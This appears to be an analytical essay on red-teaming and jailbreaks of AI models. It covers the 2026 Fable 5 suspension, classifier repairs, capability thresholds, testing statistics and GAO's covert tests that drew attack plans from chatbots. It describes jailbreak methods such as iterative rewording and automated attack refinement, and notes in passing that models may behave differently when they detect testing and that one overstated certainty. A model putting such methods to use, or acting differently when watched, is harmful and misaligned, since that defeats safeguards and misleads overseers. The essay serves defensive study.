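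Even with a common scale, someone has to score each finding. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he writes that, in his experience, developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the findings are, and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards. CNAS proposes that the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity.

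### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards heavily before release and doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One external partner sent the model harmful cyber requests in single messages, some using techniques from a set of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the requests. The least reassuring result came from AISI, which made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. According to CNAS, AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic said at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and costly to find.

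Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards. By Anthropic's later account, they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities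 of all leading models, including those of other developers. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

On Friday, 12 June, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Early that evening, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. This was the first time the US government had used export controls, its restrictions on sending sensitive technology abroad, to limit access to an AI model.

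Officials believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level had to go through the administration first, so the government could make sure its own security was ready. Another person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the issue serious but easy to resolve.

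Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that recalling products over such findings would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It later tested other models, and several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and The Decoder reports that she did not consider the method a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that she and other security experts signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls.

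Anthropic's tests are strong evidence that this output gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but they do not fully answer the officials' concern. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, and a partner had got past those safeguards almost at once. An official could reasonably worry that the next person would get further, regardless of what weaker models could do with the examples in Amazon's report. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for more than two weeks, Anthropic said that the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos-class models. If that is right, the finding had no capability gain and belongs at the bottom of Anthropic's scale. Anthropic drafted that scale after the dispute and had an interest in the result, although Amazon was among its partners in the work.

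During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. It may still miss other techniques, but Fable 5's safeguards held when FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in late July.

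The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. It is unclear from this whether officials had come to see the original jailbreak as minor or thought it dangerous until the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That would suggest officials had come to see the jailbreak as minor, but we have only the company's account of the researchers' view.

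The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. Anthropic says it moved quickly to address the bypass, while Sacks says it refused to fix the jailbreak before the order. Axios' source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on the Friday, gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. An official says the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model.

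Politics may have played a part. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted soon after the shutdown that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The most important gap is what the other companies that contacted officials had found. If it was worse than what Amazon found, Anthropic's tests of the flaws in Amazon's report would not settle how serious the danger was.

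## How red-team findings reduce misuse

Amazon's finding made Fable 5 harder to misuse only because Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the technique. If the company had filed the report and moved on, the weakness would have remained, however severe reviewers thought it was. Red-teaming reduces misuse only through what developers do with the results. The case that it does so has five premises:

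1. Testers find weaknesses that attackers would otherwise find.
2. Developers can repair those weaknesses.
3. The repairs also stop attacks that differ from the reported example.
4. The attacks that remain cost more than most threat actors will pay.
5. The price in blocked legitimate use is acceptable.

The price has to be part of the argument because a developer could stop nearly all misuse by blocking nearly every request.

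Red-teaming can reduce misuse even if testers don't find every weakness, as long as they find a good share of those that attackers would use. Deep access helps them do this. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI's testers unreleased prototypes of its biology safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. With this access, a small team can work much faster than an outsider could. OpenAI acknowledges that the team can also find failures that attackers would rarely reach. The number of weaknesses that testers report therefore probably overstates the number of real attacks that fixing them prevents.

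### Ways to act on a finding

GovAI groups safeguards by whether they change the model, change how the developer offers it, or inform the decision to release it. A red-team finding can lead to any of these three kinds of safeguard.

The most direct response to red-team findings is to retrain the model on the attacks. Engineers collect the conversations in which the model gave harmful help, pair each request with the answer it should have given, and add reworded versions. They also include harmless requests on the same subjects with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse every request on those subjects. After training, they attack the model again with examples they had held back from the training data.

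Changing a classifier is usually faster than changing the model. Engineers can retune the classifier by moving the threshold at which it blocks a request, or retrain it on new examples. Retuning takes effect at once, while retraining takes longer but can teach the classifier to separate requests it used to confuse.

These repairs suit jailbreaks. Testers who work with safeguards off may instead find that the model has a dangerous ability, and the developer then has to decide what to do about that ability. The developer can remove the relevant material from the next model's training data. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 lacks some of the offensive cyber ability of Anthropic's strongest models, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training.

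The developer can also restrict the ability to vetted users. Anyone can use Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, but organisations that want Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, have to apply through a life sciences or cybersecurity verification programme (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises similar access to its biology models for institutions that have the expertise and safeguards to use them responsibly. Vetting lets defenders keep the ability, but someone could steal a vetted user's account.

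The most drastic response to red-team findings is to delay or withhold the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work because of its cyber abilities. Developers have strong commercial reasons to look for milder responses. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all biology questions because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

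### Capability thresholds

A developer that chooses its response after seeing the test results may be tempted to pick the cheapest one. Capability thresholds are meant to prevent this by committing the developer to a response in advance.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, potentially causing catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can stand in for the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit, and whose scarcity is now the main obstacle.

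Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) shows how test results lead to safeguards. On two long virology tasks that the model carried out alone, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, a little above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has reached CB-1, but it treats this one as if it had. It therefore runs classifiers on conversations in real time, controls who is exempt from them, pays for reports of jailbreaks, investigates misuse, prepares rapid fixes for new jailbreaks, and protects the model's weights from theft.

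The decision about CB-2 depended more on red-teaming. Experts worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With ratings that far apart, the result must depend heavily on who takes part.

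No expert gave the model a 4. Reviewers found that it rarely produced original ideas, presented guesses as figures, and reassured users about obstacles that turned out to be real. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a top specialist and so had not reached CB-2. The company still kept the extra restrictions on dual-use biology research that it had applied to Mythos 5. Later that month, it reached the same judgement about another model and applied the same biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

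Werner's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold called High, which in biology concerns models that could help users with limited expertise create biological threats. The first model OpenAI treated as High in biology was ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. The company turned on stronger safeguards when it released the model in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the planned protections. Automated systems and human reviewers look for biological misuse, and OpenAI can suspend accounts and, in egregious cases, notify the police. The company also hires expert red-teamers to attack all these defences together.

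A threshold constrains a developer only if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but asks what result would have shown that it had. The evidence he quotes could support either side. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without the model, but no report from these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He expects some future model to be a sudden advance and doubts that this kind of testing will detect it beforehand.

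The wording of a threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", before Anthropic rewrote it around replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version looks harder to meet, because a model could plausibly help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a post on LessWrong, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups and to commission independent risk assessments, both of which would help. For now CB-1 constrains Anthropic more than CB-2 does, because the company treats doubt about CB-1 as a reason to add protection.

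### Repairs during joint testing

AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic provides the most detailed public evidence that developers can fix the weaknesses testers find. In May 2025, AISI began looking for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

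AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes to the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or training its classifiers further. Some weaknesses were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material pass in or out without triggering a check. Better refusal training would not have fixed those, and testers who examined only the model would have missed them. By the end, AISI considered the complete system substantially stronger.

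AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic used with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company used the findings to improve the classifiers. Both companies had an interest in showing that the partnerships worked, and neither published success rates from before and after the fixes. AISI's statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that its testers had deep access but gives no measurements.

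UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) offers better evidence that repairs are part of the reason models have become harder to attack. AISI used attacks from a public contest to test whether capability explains resistance to attack, and found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation between models. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into building, testing and deploying them.

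A fix also has to be turned on to reduce misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. A red team attacking the public product would have had no reason to notice it.

### Patching one example at a time

One objection to red-teaming is that people can phrase the same dangerous request in endless ways. If each repair stops only the reported wording, an attacker needs just one wording that testers missed, even if they found a hundred others. Some evidence supports this objection. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including systems whose developers had already repaired many earlier jailbreaks.

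When government testers built a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's classifiers, the company restructured its safeguards to address the underlying class of weakness, rather than training the classifiers to recognise that one attack. OpenAI used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. A set is more useful than a single example because engineers can train on some of the attacks and check whether the system also stops the rest.

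Layered defences best answer the objection because some layers can work without recognising the particular jailbreak. An attacker usually has to fail many times before finding a new universal jailbreak, and those failures can attract attention. For example, if each attempt independently has a 2% chance of alerting the developer, an attacker who needs 200 attempts has less than a 2% chance of finishing without an alert. By the end of AISI's work with OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing.

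That inference is reasonable, but the exercise didn't test it because OpenAI had switched off its bans. An attacker could also spread the attempts over many accounts, or get a finished jailbreak from someone else.

Monitoring can still catch an attacker who has started using a jailbreak. NTI's *Risky Business* reports OpenAI's conclusion that making a biological weapon with a model's help would take weeks or months of repeated questions. A developer has much less time to notice a cyberattack, which may take only a few hours.

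Fast repairs limit the damage from a jailbreak that other defenses miss. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an outsider take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The exploit combined ordinary software flaws with an attack on the model. A weakness in a classifier may take longer to repair.

The objection is therefore strong against any single repair but weaker against the whole system. A developer that only adds each reported jailbreak to its training data will stay behind attackers, but if it also watches for repeated failures and closes accounts, it can stop some attacks that no tester has seen.

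### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's clearest measurement of how much effort an attack takes comes from tests of two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For each one, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer requests for help with biological misuse. With the earlier system, the expert needed 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. With the later system, the expert needed more than seven hours and a new, complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time.

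The time needed rose about fortyfold. The task also came to require inventing a new attack, which few people can do, instead of copying a public trick from a forum. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did. This supports the premise that most threat actors will not put in the effort, at least for a lone novice who wants help with biology. A state or a well-organised criminal group could easily spare seven hours of an expert's time.

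Two systems, with one time for each, are weak evidence of a trend, because another tester might have been luckier or known a different trick. AISI does not name the systems, so outsiders cannot attribute the increase to a particular developer's repairs. AISI's later attack on Fable 5 took hours to days, which is roughly consistent with the increase.

Biology is also one of the best-defended subjects. For another model, AISI needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but 10 minutes for a different kind of misuse. The effort required also varies between developers. A fortyfold increase in one field is therefore weak evidence of similar progress against fraud or cyberattacks.

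Expert hours measure how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, and only the first attacker has to spend that time. If that person shares it with a thousand others before the developer fixes it, seven hours of work comes to about 25 seconds per person. Discovering a jailbreak may also take fewer hours as automated tools spread, even if safeguards stay equally strong. AISI and CAISI have built software that improves attacks automatically, and they used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one against Anthropic's classifiers.

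The measurement also ends once the model answers. AISI warns that its success rates do not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could understand them. The rise from minutes to hours is evidence that safeguards became harder to defeat, but it does not show that the risk of an attack fell fortyfold.

### The price of blocking

A safety test that counted only refusals would give its highest score to a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) makes this point and introduces an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. The index, which covers harms with almost no legitimate use, gives more weight to refusals. Biology is harder to score because so much of it is dual-use.

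The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a model receives a million harmless biology questions a day and 100 dangerous ones.

| Classifier | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 1 | 200,000 |
| Looser threshold | 3 | 30,000 |
| Very loose threshold | 20 | 1,000 |
| Retrained classifier | 1 | 30,000 |

The first three rows show the same classifier at different thresholds. Loosening the strict threshold unblocks 170,000 harmless requests a day and lets two more dangerous ones through. Loosening it again unblocks only 29,000 more harmless requests and lets another 17 dangerous ones through. Retraining gives a better result than either change because the classifier has learned to tell the two kinds of request apart. Even at the very loose threshold, more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless, because dangerous ones are so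 rare.

Whether the strict threshold is worth it depends on what a missed request leads to. If each missed request had a one in ten million chance of causing an attack that killed 10,000 people, two more misses would mean 0.002 expected deaths a day, and it would be hard to justify blocking 170,000 questions to prevent them. If the chance were one in a thousand, two more misses would mean 20 expected deaths a day, and the strict threshold would be an easy choice. Nobody knows the real probability, which depends on how much uplift the model gives.

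Fable 5 began with strict biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false positives because its tests showed the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. Users lost less than they would have from a refusal, because a weaker model answered the blocked questions. For a pupil's question about cells, its answer was probably just as good as Fable 5's.

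Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, which sets out what to block and what to allow, describing harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the version it released on 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks, when the weaker model takes over, by about 85%. People who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework should see the biggest difference.

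The update shows that the original classifier caused more fallbacks than necessary. About 85% of them involved requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later. The company checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how many dangerous requests either version missed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the change resembles a move from the first row of the table to the last, with no loss of protection, or to the second, with three times as many misses.

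Cyber safeguards can also interfere with work unrelated to security. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so a difference between their scores shows the effect of the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards affecting tasks that involved no cyber work. Many programmers would accept that loss to use the model.

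The safeguards restrict professional biologists much more. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These restrictions are acceptable for biologists only if vetting works well. By September, approved life scientists could use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions, while those without approval still had to use a weaker model for much of their work.

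## What a test that finds nothing shows

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak. AISI's testers made progress toward one in a brief first round. Someone who saw only the bounty's result might have concluded that no universal jailbreak existed.

A test that finds nothing shows only that particular testers, using particular methods, did not find a weakness in the time they had. A single later success would still prove that a weakness exists, no matter how many people had failed before. How reassuring a failed test is depends on how likely the testers were to find a weakness if there was one.

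Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness, and that testers would find it 80% of the time if it existed. If the testers find nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. These numbers are invented, and 50% is probably too low a starting point for universal jailbreaks, because by December 2025 AISI had found one in every system it had tested. Someone who starts at 95% should still put the chance at about 79% after a test that catches 80% of weaknesses finds nothing.

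### What 300 clean trials rule out

If testers choose their attempts at random, they can calculate how much a clean result rules out. Suppose they draw *n* requests at random from a large pool of harmful ones, and each request independently has the same chance *p* of getting harmful help. The chance that one request fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

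**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

According to what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who see no successes in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, only about one set of 300 trials in 20 would produce no successes, and if it were higher, even fewer would. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

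The bound holds only if testers recognise every success. If their judge misses half of the harmful answers, the true success rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 trials with no recorded success. Automated judges do miss some harmful answers, as Wan and colleagues found when they compared eight of them.

An attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 minus the chance that they all fail:

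**P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting harmful help, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A model can therefore pass 300 random trials and still give harmful help to most attackers who try 100 times.

Rarer failures are much harder for testers to find, but they still happen often in a product that many people use:

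| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 300 trials find nothing | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Expected successes in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 1% | 10 |

Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If the users of a popular chatbot sent it 100,000 harmful requests a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce about ten harmful answers a day, or more than 3,600 a year. That might be tolerable for most kinds of harm. It would be harder to accept if the answers could help someone kill thousands of people, although most recipients would still be unable to use them.

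### Retries on a real model

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, measures how often single attempts succeed against leading models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a 2.9% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, for attempts to get help with biological weapons. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts and about a 95% chance within 100.

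The assumption of independence matters a lot because 2.9% is an average over different attacks. In an extreme case, 2.9% of the attacks would always work and the others never would. An attacker who knew one of the working attacks would then need only one try, and repeating any other attack would never help. The calculation best describes an attacker who picks a new attack at random each time and whose account the developer never closes.

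Figures from Gray Swan's public contests suggest that some people are much more likely than others to get past a model's safeguards. The company says 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 of those messages (2.8%) succeeded. If every message had the same chance of success, about 94% of people who sent 100 messages would have succeeded at least once. But only 1,179 participants, roughly one in four, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill and method probably explain much of the gap.

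### Attackers do not choose at random

The 3/n bound applies only to the pool of requests that the testers sampled from. Suppose there are a million ways to phrase a dangerous request, and ten of them work. Testers who try 300 at random will almost certainly find nothing, and they will correctly conclude that the average success rate is below 1%. But an attacker who knows one of the ten will succeed every time.

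Attackers can use a model's responses to guide their search for such a phrasing. A refusal may show them which part of a request triggered it, and a partial answer may show them which approach is worth pursuing, so their chances can improve with each failure. Software can do this too. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, an explainer from the US government's auditors, describes attacks that keep rewording a prompt until it works. Attackers also share what they learn, so a method that took months to find may take a minute to copy. They can keep looking for as long as the product is available, whereas testers usually have a deadline.

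More random trials would not solve this problem. Red-teamers come closer because, like attackers, they choose their attempts and learn from failures, but this also means the formula does not apply to their results. A skilled team's 300 failed attempts may be better evidence of safety than 30,000 failures from a fixed list, but nobody can convert them into an upper limit on an attacker's chances. Reporting how much effort testers of a given skill spent is more informative. AISI does this when it measures the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak.

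### What testers did not try

Even skilled testers will miss a harm they never look for. A test's coverage is the range of harms, languages, users and kinds of conversation it includes. A red team that spends two weeks on English requests about explosives learns little about Hausa requests about poisons.

What testers look for depends partly on their instructions. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, run by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and had a language model rewrite them to cover physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy, each at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed named a particular poison.

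This produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and used them against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The researchers kept the attacker, its method and the AI judge the same so that differences in the results would come from the instructions.

The least and most detailed descriptions of the harm led to more successful attacks than intermediate ones. Short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, but less often when they defined harm explicitly. The last result is awkward for developers because graders need clear definitions to judge answers consistently. Developers could perhaps give the definitions to graders but not to attackers.

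The findings about length, examples and definitions are less certain than those about detail. The researchers deliberately varied the type of harm and the level of detail, but the other features came from the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The attackers were AI agents, and people might respond differently to the same instructions, but automated exercises are now common enough for the results to matter anyway. The patterns also appeared when the researchers used a leading model as both attacker and target.

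Feffer and colleagues conclude that the coverage of an exercise is "a design decision rather than a discovery". They want organisations to publish the instructions they gave testers along with the results, but many don't. Without the instructions, a reader who learns that testers found no case of the model helping with extortion can't tell whether anyone asked it to. There is good reason to keep some instructions secret, since a detailed list of attacks could help criminals, but a developer could at least state which harms, languages and kinds of conversation its testers tried.

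Many testers also reuse collections of attack prompts written by others. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) report how 22 people who create or work with such collections described their work. The researchers found that these practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook who is using the model, in what setting, and through what kind of interaction. Some risks appear only over a long conversation, or when people switch languages or come from different cultures, so a list of single prompts will not reveal them. Most existing collections are in English, and a team that reuses one also inherits its gaps.

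The interviews are good evidence of how these practitioners think, but they can't show how many dangerous failures go unnoticed as a result. A developer's weapons specialists may also work differently from people who build general collections. Still, neglecting long conversations is worrying for weapons too, because a user can split a project into many questions that each look harmless.

Developers can sometimes estimate how much their testers have missed by having two teams work separately, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many of a second catch are marked. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's 20, so it probably found about a quarter of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams have found 30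 of them. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses, and neither will find a kind that nobody thought to look for.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) warns that a model may still have problems if red-teamers find none. This applies most strongly to new abilities, because testers have little experience of what could go wrong with them.

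### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A test of a model's capabilities can look reassuring because the testers did not draw out everything the model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. They may have used poor prompts, given the model no tools, or stopped too soon. The model's refusals may also have hidden some of what it can do.

Two experiments show how large the effect can be. In Zhang and colleagues' study of written biology problems, judging the models by novices' results would have missed about half of the models' ability on the molecular biology test. In the experiment on instructions, the AI attacker's first drafts failed when the researchers sent them unchanged. The researchers could compare the instructions only after adding a program that refined each attack in response to the target's answers. If they had stopped at the first drafts, they might have concluded that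 the models were safe.

The number of attempts matters when testing capabilities as well as safeguards. If a model completes a task in 5% of its runs, a tester who runs it once will probably conclude that it cannot do the task. In 20 independent runs, the model has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. How much this helps an attacker depends on how easily they can recognise the successful run. A hacker can run 20 programs and see which one works, but a novice with 20 different laboratory protocols may have no way to choose between them and could need months to try them all.

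Models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them, which would make even a careful test misleading.

Testers can reduce under-elicitation by giving the model better tools, trying many approaches and asking specialists to work with it. But they cannot prove that nobody will find a better method, so a developer should leave a margin between the abilities it measured and the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic does something like this when it applies the CB-1 safeguards to a model without being sure that the model has reached the CB-1 threshold.

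### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It released the results in November. With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each. All four produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

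*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, describes the design in more detail. The investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from academic studies, the standards agency NIST and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each follow-up on the previous answer, and succeeded on every platform. They had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without a result, but each took less than half that time.

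If GAO had used only the prewritten prompts, it would have found nothing on any of the four platforms. According to GAO, the techniques that eventually worked were common, so the investigators did not need the skills of a research laboratory. But they were professionals who had time and could consult experts, and GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A frightened or impatient novice might have given up after the first refusals.

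### What "viable" meant

GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out using what the platform had supplied. A viable plan could still fail, as Brinsa points out, because success would also depend on conditions such as traffic, weather and the police. To check the plans, investigators did their own research, visited some of the suggested locations and consulted specialists, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad and an official from an association of electric companies. They did not build or attack anything, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step.

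According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs information technology and cybersecurity audits at GAO, said experts had confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. This is stronger evidence than most red-teaming exercises offer, because people with relevant experience checked the answers against the real world. The plans also contained mistakes, including roads in the wrong place in one and an overlooked obstacle in another, according to Mascaro's Associated Press story *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). A careful attacker might have noticed such mistakes on a visit, but they are a reason to doubt GAO's statement that it "could have caused grave harm" by carrying out the plans. The statement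 may be true, but the tests could not establish it.

GAO's description of its tests includes no comparison with people who planned the same attacks without AI. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but argues that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, the chatbots mainly made planning faster, and a tool that saves a would-be bomber several weeks of work is still dangerous. But without a second team that used only a search engine, GAO could only estimate the time saved. The tests are better evidence that the safeguards failed than that the chatbots made an attack more likely to succeed.

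### How the companies responded

The companies had some grounds for saying that their safeguards partly worked. Each of the four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point. One company told GAO that its model gave harmless answers to about a third of more than 300 prompts, refused another third, and suggested something less harmful in response to the rest. According to FedScoop, Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted.

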